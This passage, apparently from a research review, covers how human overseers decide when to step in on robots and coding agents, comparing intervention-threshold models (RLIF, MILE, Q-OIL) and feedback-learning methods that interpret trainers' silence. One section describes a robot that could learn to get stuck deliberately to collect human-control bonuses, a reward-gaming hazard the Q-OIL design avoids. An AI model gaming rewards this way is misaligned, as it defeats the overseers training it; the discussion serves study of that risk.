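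*Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control* (Stankovic, Rantanen and Ponomarenko, 2011) tried to separate the judgement of risk from the decision to act. Fourteen licensed controllers rated the same situations for the risk of a conflict, averaging 7.30, and for the likelihood that they would intervene, averaging 9.27. This fits the idea that people step in for reasons beyond the risk they see. But the researchers asked about three kinds of intervention and kept the highest rating, which would raise the intervention score anyway. The seven controllers who gave lower risk ratings were also more experienced, so even in air traffic control, experience does not always go with more caution.

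We can reconcile most of this if experience teaches people how the thing they supervise tends to behave. People who have often seen a robot free itself learn to wait, while air traffic controllers learn to leave a margin because aircraft often stray from their predicted paths. The stakes matter too, since a stuck robot wastes a few minutes, but a controller who misses a conflict or a driver who takes over too late can get people killed.

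### Approving and interrupting coding agents

AI coding agents write code and run commands for their users, who can supervise them in two ways. They can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how this changes as people use Claude Code, the company's own agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the work the agent does between one prompt and the next.)

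Anthropic attributes the trend to experienced users supervising differently. New users who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Counting only interruptions would make them look more permissive than they are. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may just have found the setting that changes this, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who dislike the tool probably give up long before their 750th session, so part of the trend may reflect who stays.

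Longer turns could also explain some of the rise in interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which a language model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. These ratings measure understanding of the task, not how long someone has used the tool, but if turn lengths differed as much between new and long-standing users, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and long-standing users 0.75 times. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of work and other factors, the difference was smaller, at 9% more actions for each of the four steps from novice to expert. With that figure, long-standing users would still interrupt more often per action.

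Novices also abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An abandoned session contains no final correction that an agent could use to learn what the user wanted.

Interruptions also account for only a small part of what users object to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Some interruptions are not objections. Anthropic's list of common reasons for interrupting includes already having enough help to continue alone (7%) and wanting to do the next step oneself (7%).

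Approvals are just as hard to interpret. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to do this more. So did those aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% of whom often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. A training method that counts approval as agreement would treat these barely reviewed actions as good behaviour.

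The survey also had developers rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. Because the ratings are self-reported, some of the 27.6% may come from people using the five-point scale differently. Taken at face value, it implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two ratings by the same developer. If the timings in Jiang and colleagues' tunnels were equally correlated within each person, the p-value for the effect of experience would rise from 0.006 to about 0.07.

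## Eight people correcting a robot arm: formulas for when an overseer steps in

People's thresholds are easier to compare when each is written as a number in a formula that predicts when that person will step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested such formulas on eight people with experience operating robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They watched the arm through two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs, one for each person and task, included about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded time steps.

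The researchers compared RLIF's rule, which is based on the quality of the robot's current action, with a new rule based on the robot's recent progress. They did not include MILE's formula, which adds a penalty for stepping in and is the easiest of the three to personalize.

### Stepping in when the robot's action is worse by a margin

The simulated overseers in RLIF use a reference action value, Q_ref, to compare the robot's action with their own. An intervention is likely when:

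**Q_ref(s, own action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ**

If this holds, the overseer steps in with probability β, which Luo and colleagues set close to 1, for example 0.95. Otherwise the probability is 1 − β, or 5% in this example. The margin δ is the intervention threshold, and β limits the overseer's sensitivity. Over 50 steps in which the robot does nothing wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

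In their experiments, Luo and colleagues used a relative margin. The overseer was likely to step in when the value of the robot's action was less than 97% of the value of their own. If their own action is worth 100, they tolerate a loss of 3, and if it is worth 10, a loss of 0.3.

RLIF gives a penalty of −1 for the step before a takeover, and reinforcement learning passes that penalty back to earlier steps at a discount. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, an action that always leads to a single takeover 20 steps later has an action value of about −0.82. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the situation that led to the takeover as well as the final mistake.

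To find out how much the timing of interventions matters, Luo and colleagues compared the margin rule with interventions at random moments. The simulated overseers ranged from very poor to excellent at the task. These are the average results, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

| Task | RLIF, margin rule | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
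| Walking | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

The timing of interventions clearly carries information, but the policy scored 90.9 even with random timing, so it was also learning from something else. Each run started with recordings of an expert, in which every step had a reward of 0. These recordings probably drew the policy towards the expert's behaviour regardless of when anyone intervened.

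On the walking task, the researchers also varied how well the overseer judged the robot. An overseer who walked poorly (about 20 on the same scale) but had excellent judgement trained a policy that scored 102.9, while an excellent walker with very poor judgement trained one that scored 78.9 ± 50. RLIF seems to depend more on the overseer's ability to recognise trouble than on their ability to fix it.

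Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one. Part of this limit depends on the overseer's threshold:

**δ × ε / (1 − γ)**

Here ε is how often the policy's choice differs from the overseer's, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.2, the extra loss can reach 2 if the margin is 0.1, and 10 if it is 0.5. These are worst cases, but they fit the finding by Pronovost and colleagues that RLIF got worse as overseers became more lenient.

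RLIF also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. It learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 test attempts. On another task, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds.

### A cost of stepping in

Under RLIF's rule, a tiny change in the robot's action can move the chance of an intervention from 5% to 95%. In MILE, the chance rises gradually. Korkmaz and Bıyık also point out that people supervising a physical robot have to decide before they see its next action, so they compare their own action with what they expect the robot to do:

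**chance of intervening = Φ(Q of own action − expected Q of the robot's action − c)**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for 0, 0.84 for 1, 0.16 for −1 and 0.02 for −2. *c* is the burden of intervening, such as the effort of picking up the controls. If *c* is high, the overseer steps in only when their own action would be much better than the robot's.

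Nobody has written down Q for most robot tasks, so Korkmaz and Bıyık replace it with something a program can compute. They assume the overseer chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, so an action whose Q is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The difference in Q between two actions then equals the difference between their log probabilities. They train two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the overseer's mental model of the robot, until the networks predict when the overseer stepped in and what the overseer did.

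The policy also changes when the overseer doesn't intervene. If the networks predict a 70% chance of an intervention and none comes, training shrinks the gap between the policy's preferred action and the one the overseer expected from the robot. Unlike methods that copy the robot's actions at these steps, MILE takes the lack of an intervention to mean only that the robot's action was probably not bad enough to justify one.

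In simulation, MILE had the best or joint best result on all four tasks after 15 episodes, but the simulated overseers followed MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. In a test with a real person and a robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, MILE succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other methods improved little.

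Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same arm. Each person corrected it over five attempts in one experiment and over five rounds of two attempts in another, and could step in as often as they liked. They were in control about 30–40% of the time, so always guessing "no intervention" would be right 60–70% of the time. MILE predicted interventions more accurately than that, and more accurately than a neural network trained on earlier rounds to predict them directly. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

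People's costs may well have differed, but Korkmaz and Bıyık set *c* by hand for each task, not for each person. They acknowledge that the formula uses only the current state, so it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. To help participants predict this, the researchers had shown each of them three attempts by the starting policy.

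### Stepping in when progress is lost

Teegavarapu and colleagues take the recent past into account. Let V(s) be the value of a state, meaning the future reward to expect from there if the robot acts as well as possible. Their simulated overseer is more likely to step in when:

**V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ**

This δ is the progress the overseer demands over *k* steps, so a higher δ makes the overseer more cautious. RLIF uses δ for a different quantity, and raising it makes the overseer more permissive.

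The researchers tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5. A window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158 fit the human data best. The researchers describe people as stepping in when progress stalls, but a negative threshold means the value has to fall by a fair amount before an intervention becomes likely.

We can convert this into distance. The robot earns a reward only when it completes the task, so the value of a state is about 0.99^d, where *d* is the number of steps still needed. A fall from 0.80 to 0.64 means the robot has gone from 22 steps away from the goal to 44. If the robot is more than about 184 steps away, the value is already below 0.158 and cannot fall by that much. The fitted rule therefore allows more lost ground when the goal is far away, which may come from the discounting rather than from how people think.

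The researchers then tested the rules on held-out human data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Action quality | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

The random rule's precision implies that people intervened in about 84 of every 1,000 cases. The progress rule would flag about 290 of the 1,000 and catch 51 of the 84 interventions. The action rule would flag 331 and catch 38. Interventions were nearly four times as common in the cases the progress rule flagged as in the rest. For the action rule, they were 1.6 times as common. But more than four in five of the progress rule's flags were false alarms, so most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment remains unexplained.

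The action rule may have done poorly partly because a single action rarely matters much. An action that wastes two steps lowers the value by only about 2%, a difference that errors in a learned value function can easily hide. People also react late, when the worst action may already be over. Looking back over nine steps helps with both problems.

The study's instructions may have encouraged participants to think about progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues explained the intervention protocol beforehand, and they report that participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions used similar words, they would account for part of this finding.

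It has independent support, though, and not only from the novices in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to supervise a real four-legged robot without telling them what strategy to use. The participants mainly watched for the robot to stand still, slow down or return to places it had already explored.

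The choice of formula also affects which training method looks best. Four people each supervised training with six methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Simulated overseers who followed the progress rule ranked the six methods in the same order as real people did. The action rule and random timing produced different rankings, and the action rule favoured HG-DAgger. Results from simulated overseers, including those for RLIF and MILE above, therefore depend partly on how the researchers assumed people would behave.

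### How good the corrections were

After taking over, people often did little better than the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a well-trained reference policy to estimate the value of each action. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If the two were equally good, the figure would be about 50%.

The reference policy also gives an estimate of how much time a poor action adds. After a typical correction, the remaining time to the goal was 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations. In 83% of interventions, the robot approached the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal.

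These figures may be too harsh. A person might grasp an object from the left when the reference policy has learned to grasp it from the right. The human's action then gets a low value even though the plan would work. The trained policies also preferred different actions from people in the same states, although both succeeded about 70–80% of the time.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with MILE's assumption that people step in because their own action is better. Some participants may have overestimated their skill, as the novices in the tunnels seem to have done. Others may have felt that the robot was making no progress and that any change was worth trying.

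How often a person's corrections are better than what the robot was doing depends partly on their threshold, so the person at 70% doesn't necessarily deserve more weight than the one at 52%. A cautious overseer often takes over while the robot is still doing reasonably well, which leaves less room for improvement, whereas a permissive one waits until almost anything would be better. To compare their skill fairly, we would need to see both take over in the same states.

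Another way to check corrections is to replay a state with and without the intervention. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* did this in simulation for 40 states in which a robot was exploring, and the robot covered 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). The help came from simulated users based on the people in the tunnel study. This comparison needs no estimate of the best action, and researchers could run it separately for each overseer.

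Quality also varies from one part of a task to another. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* analysed 20 human demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot. People acted consistently when picking up the knot and inconsistently when the task required precision. The paper's method, SiLRI, therefore requires the policy to stay within κ times the human standard deviation of the average human action. Where people are inconsistent, the policy has more freedom to follow the task reward. On real robots, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading earlier method needed.

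With several overseers, this approach would treat disagreement between people as inconsistency within one person. In the earlier junction example, Anna brakes at 40 metres on average and Ben at 20, each with a standard deviation of 6. If each supplies half of the data, the pooled average is 30 metres and the pooled standard deviation is 11.7 (the square root of 6² + 10²). With κ at 1, the policy could then brake anywhere between about 18 and 42 metres. That range includes both Anna's and Ben's averages, so the task reward would determine which of them the policy brakes closer to.

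### Using corrections as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues developed a training method, Q-OIL, from these findings. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task and a small bonus, *b*, for every step in which a person is in control. The bonus encourages the policy to explore what people do without forcing it to copy them exactly.

If a single network learned the values from both kinds of reward, the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. Suppose a takeover lasts 20 steps and each step earns a bonus of 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 20 bonuses are worth about 1.8, which is more than the reward of 1 for completing the task. The network would then assign high values to the actions that lead to the takeover.

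To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two critics, networks that estimate action values:

- The task critic uses only the task reward.
- The optimistic critic adds the bonus to the reward for the current step, but takes its estimate of all later rewards from the task critic.

The policy chooses actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. Under this arrangement, a human correction gets a bonus of 0.1, and the mistakes that led to it get none. When the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, success stayed stable with two critics, but with only one critic it fell when the bonus was high.

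On three tasks with a real robot arm and a single human supervisor, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve large pretrained policies for two-armed robots. On a task of putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in half of 30 attempts, while the same method without the bonus never succeeded. On a pouring task, the success rate was 70% with the bonus and 30% without it, but each version had only ten attempts. Q-OIL's advantage depends on how good the corrections are. HG-DAgger was competitive when the simulated overseers were flawless, and Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest overseers.

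If Anna and Ben supervised the same Q-OIL policy, Anna would still influence its early exploration more than Ben, because most of the bonuses would go to her corrections. But interventions become rarer as the policy improves, so the bonus gradually matters less, though a small term that copies corrections remains. The policy's caution would eventually depend mostly on the task reward, which somebody has to specify. The rewards in these experiments recorded only whether the robot completed the task, not how much risk is acceptable.

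### Giving each overseer their own cost

In MILE's formula, *c* does not have to be the same for everyone. Suppose that Anna's cost is 0.5 and Ben's is 2. When the robot has a fault, the value gap between the overseer's action and the robot's expected action is 1, and when the robot is fine, the gap is 0. The formula then gives:

| | Anna (c = 0.5) | Ben (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of intervening if there is a fault | 0.69 | 0.16 |
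| Chance of intervening if there is none | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Evidence for a fault from an intervention | 2.2 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Evidence against a fault from silence | 2.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The last two rows compare how likely the same behaviour is with and without a fault. Ben seldom steps in, but he is about seven times as likely to do so when there is a fault, so his interventions are strong evidence of one. His silence is only weak evidence that there is no fault, because he usually stays silent either way. Anna's interventions are weaker evidence than Ben's, but her silence is stronger evidence.

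If 20% of situations involve a fault, an intervention by Ben raises the probability of a fault to 64%, and one by Anna raises it to 36%. When Ben doesn't intervene, the probability falls to 18%, and when Anna doesn't, it falls to 10%. A model that gave both the average cost of 1.25 would treat every intervention as 3.8-to-1 evidence of a fault. It would overestimate the evidence from Anna's interventions and underestimate the evidence from Ben's.

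The personal model also explains cases in which Anna and Ben behave differently. If they watch the same moment separately and only Anna steps in, the model combines odds of 2.2 to 1 for a fault with odds of 1.2 to 1 against it, to give a probability of about 33%. We would expect both Anna's intervention and Ben's silence if there is a modest chance that something is wrong.

The program would use *c* to interpret both people's behaviour, work out how good each action is, and choose the best one, so a policy trained this way would not inherit either person's threshold. That is the right approach if Ben stays silent because taking over is a nuisance. He might be happy for the car to brake earlier, as long as he doesn't have to do it himself.

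But Anna and Ben may disagree about what good driving is. Suppose intervening costs both of them 2, but Anna considers the risky action worse, so the gap she sees is always 1.5 larger than Ben's. The formula then predicts the same interventions as if they agreed about the gap and Anna's cost were 0.5. We cannot tell from the timing of their interventions whether Anna is quicker to act or cares more about safety. If we model the difference as a cost, we assume that Anna's extra caution is not evidence about how the car should drive.

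Observing how overseers act once in control, or asking them how bad the situation was, could help separate the two explanations. Another test is to make intervening harder or easier. If Ben steps in much more often when the controls are in his hands than when he has to reach for them, effort is at least part of the reason he doesn't intervene.

### Estimating each person's cost

Even if everyone agrees about what is good, researchers need a fixed scale for Q before they can compare values of *c*. The full version of MILE's formula divides the difference inside Φ by a measure of how noisy people's decisions are, so doubling Q, *c* and this noise together leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. Korkmaz and Bıyık set *c* to 3 and the noise to 1 for a simulated moon lander, and *c* to 150 and the noise to 200 for a button-pressing task. Dividing *c* by the noise gives 3 and 0.75, so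 the larger *c* doesn't show that the second overseer is more permissive.

The scale can also change during training, because MILE derives differences in Q from the policy's own probabilities. These differences grow as the policy becomes more certain of its choices, so an overseer's estimated cost would rise even if their behaviour had not changed. Estimating everyone's cost with the same fixed value function would avoid this.

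The problem gets harder if people also differ in how quickly they notice trouble. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, recruited 48 people for a driving simulator study in which the car followed another vehicle. In their model, drivers collect evidence that the car is not driving as they would, and take over when the total reaches a threshold. Drivers can differ in both their threshold and how fast they collect evidence.

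A driver who collects 0.5 units of evidence per step and has a threshold of 20 takes over after 40 steps, and so does a driver who collects one unit per step and has a threshold of 40. The data contained only 29 usable takeovers, and in the fitted model, drivers with higher thresholds also collected evidence faster. That may be a real feature of drivers, but we would see the same pattern if the data could not separate threshold from collection speed.

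Overseers also need to see comparable situations. Suppose Anna supervises a robot early in training, when the value gap is usually 1, and Ben takes over later, when it is usually 0. If both have a cost of 0.5, Anna steps in 69% of the time and Ben 31%. Someone who assumed a gap of 0.5 throughout would conclude that Anna's cost is 0 and Ben's is 1.

A good value function can correct for this, but only if its errors are similar in both periods. It is safer to have people take turns with the same version of the policy, or to show them all the same recordings, as in the tunnel study. With recordings, researchers can still find out what Ben would have done later, even if Anna intervenes early.

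The amount of data needed from each person depends on their threshold. With the example's numbers and an equal mix of faulty and normal moments, 100 independent moments would give a standard error of about 0.13 for Anna's cost and 0.19 for Ben's. Ben needs about twice as many moments as Anna for the same precision because he does the same thing nearly every time. If the robot never made a mistake, he would need more than four times as many.

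Consecutive time steps are far from independent, so the number of separate attempts measures the amount of data better than the number of steps. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people each supervised about 250 attempts. That looks like enough to estimate a rough threshold for each person, but the researchers fitted one set of parameters to all participants and tasks because they wanted a general model that would transfer to new tasks. They report that progress was lower before takeovers for every participant, which supports the general form of the rule, but people could still differ in how much lost progress they accept.

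### Models fitted to one person at a time

Some research on driving does fit thresholds to individuals. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people ride in a simulated self-driving car along the same route past several construction zones. Participants could switch the automation on and off, and regularly rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. In the model, each person has separate thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload, and uses the automation when trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold.

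For 13 of the 16 people, the fitted model reproduced whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time. But for four participants, none of the three quantities ever crossed its threshold in the model. The model was right 100% of the time for two of these four, so they never switched during the analysed part of the drive. Someone who never takes over may be extremely permissive or may not have met a situation that bothered them. We can tell from their data that their threshold was not reached, but not where it is.

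Predicting new behaviour was harder. Jeevanandam and Jain took the seven people whom the model described best, fitted it again using only the first half of each drive, and tested it on the second half. It was right more than 80% of the time for four of them, but only 36%, 41% and 67% for the others. In one of the successful cases, about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings were enough to predict all three later takeovers. One of the failures was a participant whose reported workload never changed in the first half, so the data contained no information about how that workload would respond later.

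When there is too little data to model each person separately, researchers can group similar people. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* fitted two models of how people guide a robot, one for novices and one for experts, and assigned intermediate participants to whichever group matched their performance. These models describe where people send the robot but not when they step in, because the simulated users respond only when the robot asks for help.

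*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) compares models of the trust that 51 people placed in a robot they supervised. The researchers fitted one model to each person, one to the whole group, and three to clusters of similar people. In the individual models, trust responded about equally to good and bad performance for 59% of participants, while 33% had a pessimistic pattern and 8% an optimistic one. The same approach could work for intervention costs. The estimate for a new overseer could start at the cost of a typical group and become more personal as recordings accumulate.

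## Teaching a virtual agent: what each trainer's silence means

In the examples so far, an overseer's silence has always counted at least slightly in the machine's favour. When people can reward good behaviour as well as object to bad behaviour, silence can also mean something was wrong. Many dog trainers give a treat for the right response and ignore the wrong one, so a missing treat means the dog made a mistake.

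Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, studied this with a virtual dog guarding a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The overseers, called trainers in the paper, had to teach it to run towards the rat. They could press one key to reward the dog, another to punish it, or do nothing. They ended the session when they thought the dog had learned or never would. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared.

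### Four ways of giving feedback

In a longer paper on the same experiments, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted 227 training sessions by whether the overseer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones:

| Strategy | After correct actions | After incorrect actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
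| Balanced | mostly rewards | mostly punishes | 93 |
| Reward-focused | mostly rewards | mostly silent | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | mostly silent | mostly punishes | 6 |
| Inactive | mostly silent | mostly silent | 3 |

The 2014 paper presents the same figures as numbers of participants, but only about 100 people completed a session.

The researchers recruited some of their volunteers through dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. In the first of their two volunteer studies, people with more experience of training dogs were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. They then ran the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, where 86% of 519 sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. Whether the agent looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference. The mix of strategies therefore depends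 a lot on who the overseers are, though punishment-focused people were rare among both volunteers and paid workers.

### The same silence as opposite evidence

Loftin and colleagues describe each overseer with three numbers. The error rate, ε, is the chance that the overseer misjudges whether an action was correct. If they judge it correct, they stay silent with probability μ+ and otherwise reward it. If they judge it incorrect, they stay silent with probability μ− and otherwise punish it. This gives:

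**chance of silence after a correct action = (1 − ε) × μ+ + ε × μ−**

**chance of silence after an incorrect action = ε × μ+ + (1 − ε) × μ−**

Suppose that ε is 0.05 and that a reward-focused overseer has a μ+ of 0.1 and a μ− of 0.9. The chance of silence is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a correct action, and 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 after an incorrect one. For a punishment-focused overseer, the two figures swap:

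| | Balanced (0.1, 0.1) | Reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) | Punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence after a correct action | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Silence after an incorrect action | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Evidence from silence | none | 6 to 1 that the action was wrong | 6 to 1 that it was right |

If each of the four directions starts with a 25% probability of being correct, and the dog runs left and gets no response, the probability for left falls to 5% with the reward-focused overseer and rises to 67% with the punishment-focused one. In this model, an overseer's strategy changes only the meaning of their silence. A reward is 19-to-1 evidence that the action was correct (0.95 divided by 0.05) whoever gives it, because the overseer's willingness to give rewards cancels out of the ratio.

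If equal amounts of data from a reward-focused and a punishment-focused overseer are pooled, half of all correct actions and half of all incorrect ones will have met with silence. Silence then carries no information for a program that fits a single strategy to both people, although each person's silence is strong evidence on its own. In a less even mix, the fitted strategy follows the majority's. Among the volunteers, reward-focused sessions outnumbered punishment-focused ones by 125 to 6, so a pooled model would treat silence as a sign of error, even from the few punishment-focused people, whose silence means approval.

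### Learning with and without knowing the strategy

Loftin and colleagues developed two learning programs from this model. For the simpler one, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), the researchers have to supply the overseer's strategy in advance. It works like this:

1. For each position of the rat, every direction starts with the same probability of being the correct one.
2. When a rat appears, the dog runs in the direction that is currently most probable.
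3. The program records the overseer's response. If they press several keys, only the last one counts, so they can undo a slip.
4. The program multiplies each direction's probability by the chance of that response if that direction were correct, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

If the researchers tell SABL that the overseer is balanced, silence leaves the probabilities unchanged.

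The second program, I-SABL, infers the strategy. It needs the strategy to interpret silence, but it also needs to know which actions were correct to work out the strategy. Expectation maximisation, a standard method for circular problems of this kind, improves the two estimates in turn:

1. The program starts with a random guess at the correct direction for each rat position.
2. Treating that guess as true, it goes through all values of μ+ and μ− from 0 to 1 and weights each pair by how well it explains the whole record of feedback.
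3. For each rat position, it gives every direction a score of **α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences** and picks the direction with the highest score. The weight α is always positive. The weight β is positive if the overseer seems to stay silent mostly after correct actions, and negative if the silence seems to follow mistakes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing. The dog then acts on the guess, and the process starts again after the next response.

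With the numbers above and a known trainer strategy, one silence counts about 0.6 times as much as one reward or punishment. But I-SABL needs some explicit feedback first, because a record of nothing but silence fits "silence means right" and "silence means wrong" equally well. If a trainer has rewarded the dog for chasing rats on the left and stayed silent when it ran away from them, the program can infer that silence means "wrong" and apply this to rats on the right.

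### Tests with people and with programs

In the first volunteer study, 71 of 126 people completed at least one session. The researchers compared SABL with two programs that treat a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and look for the action with the highest average. One ignores silence, and the other counts it as 0. SABL learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, versus 17% and 19% for the others. But the researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced strategy, so it ignored silence too. Its lead must come from other differences, such as treating feedback as evidence about which action is correct.

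The second study did test the value of silence. Of its 43 participants, all from dog-training forums, 26 completed a session. I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which still assumed a balanced strategy. The two algorithms took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the policy right, as we would expect if I-SABL first has to work out the trainer's strategy. About 75% of the sessions in this study began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 44% in the first study. I-SABL would have had less of an advantage with overseers like the Mechanical Turk workers, who responded to most actions, whether right or wrong.

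Simulated overseers show what happens when the program assumes the wrong strategy. On a 15-by-15 grid, an agent had to find out which of 192 policies the overseer wanted. These are the average numbers of steps it needed:

| Program | Reward-focused overseer | Punishment-focused overseer |
|---|---|---|
| SABL, correct strategy | 65 | 51 |
| I-SABL | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 153 | 191 |
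| SABL, assuming the opposite | failed in most runs | failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time, but misreading it usually prevented learning. With the punishment-focused overseer, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses, because the overseer had less to object to as the agent improved. However, the conditions were ideal, since the simulated overseers followed SABL's model exactly and I-SABL only had to choose among three strategies that always included the right one.

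### When the overseer can only take over

A person who can take over from a robot but cannot reward it resembles a punishment-focused overseer, since both object when something goes wrong and otherwise do nothing. Spencer and colleagues treat silence as a sign that the robot's action was good enough, and say they build on Loftin's work on inferring meaning from inaction.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because a takeover takes much more effort than pressing a key. In the earlier example, Ben's high threshold for intervening made his silence only 1.2-to-1 evidence that all was well. SABL with the punishment-focused settings above would treat it as 6-to-1 evidence.

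SABL also assumes that each situation has exactly one correct action, while a robot's overseer may accept several. Suppose the overseer would let the agent go left or up, and the agent tries left first. The overseer's silence raises the probability of left to 67%, so the agent keeps going left even if up would be better. A policy trained on a permissive overseer's silence can therefore get stuck on the first behaviour they tolerate.

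A takeover also shows the machine what to do, whereas a punishment only rules out one of the dog's four directions. But it's harder to tell which action prompted a takeover. The rats came one at a time, while a robot operator may be reacting to several seconds of movement. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections are often no better than what the robot was doing, so the final action before a takeover may not even be a mistake.

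### Near misses and serious mistakes

In SABL's model, a near miss is as likely to earn a punishment as a serious mistake, so there is no place for an intervention threshold. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, developed a model in which feedback depends on how far the action is from the one the overseer prefers. If *d* is that distance, then:

**chance of a reward = m × e^(−d² / 2σ²)**

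Here *m* is the chance of a reward for the preferred action, and σ sets how quickly rewards become rarer as the action gets further from it. The chance of a punishment rises with distance, and the trainer otherwise stays silent. Suppose two trainers each reward their preferred lamp brightness 90% of the time. If the lamp is two levels off, the one with a σ of 1 rewards it 12% of the time, and the one with a σ of 3 rewards it 72% of the time. A large σ therefore works much like a high intervention threshold.

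Tolerance also makes silence less informative. For example, two overseers might reward any action at most 10% of the time but punish the worst actions 90% of the time. Both stay silent about 89% of the time when the lamp is at their preferred level. When it is two levels off, the strict overseer (σ = 1) is silent 21% of the time and the tolerant one (σ = 3) 73%. The strict overseer's silence therefore favors the preferred level over the other level by about 4 to 1, and the tolerant overseer's by only 1.2 to 1.

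Their program, ABLUF, estimates σ for each person as it learns. It first holds σ fixed and estimates the preferred actions by expectation maximisation, then adjusts σ to match how quickly the person's feedback changes with distance from those actions. If someone rewards the preferred level 90% of the time and the next level 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.56, so σ is about 0.9, whatever the value of *m*.

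He and colleagues asked 40 students to teach the program how bright they wanted a lamp to be for reading, watching videos and talking. ABLUF took an average of 6.0 steps per situation to settle on one of ten brightness levels, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL. Students who set the lamp themselves took 7.9 steps, because they tended to jump from too bright to much too dark. ABLUF also beat I-SABL in a version of the dog task with 40 people.

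These results are limited evidence about real silence, however. In the lamp study, students gave "no feedback" by pressing a button with that label, so it was always a deliberate answer rather than a lapse of attention. The model also works only if the actions lie on a scale. Brightness levels do, but with directions it isn't obvious whether "up" is closer to "left" or to "down".

### When silence changes its meaning

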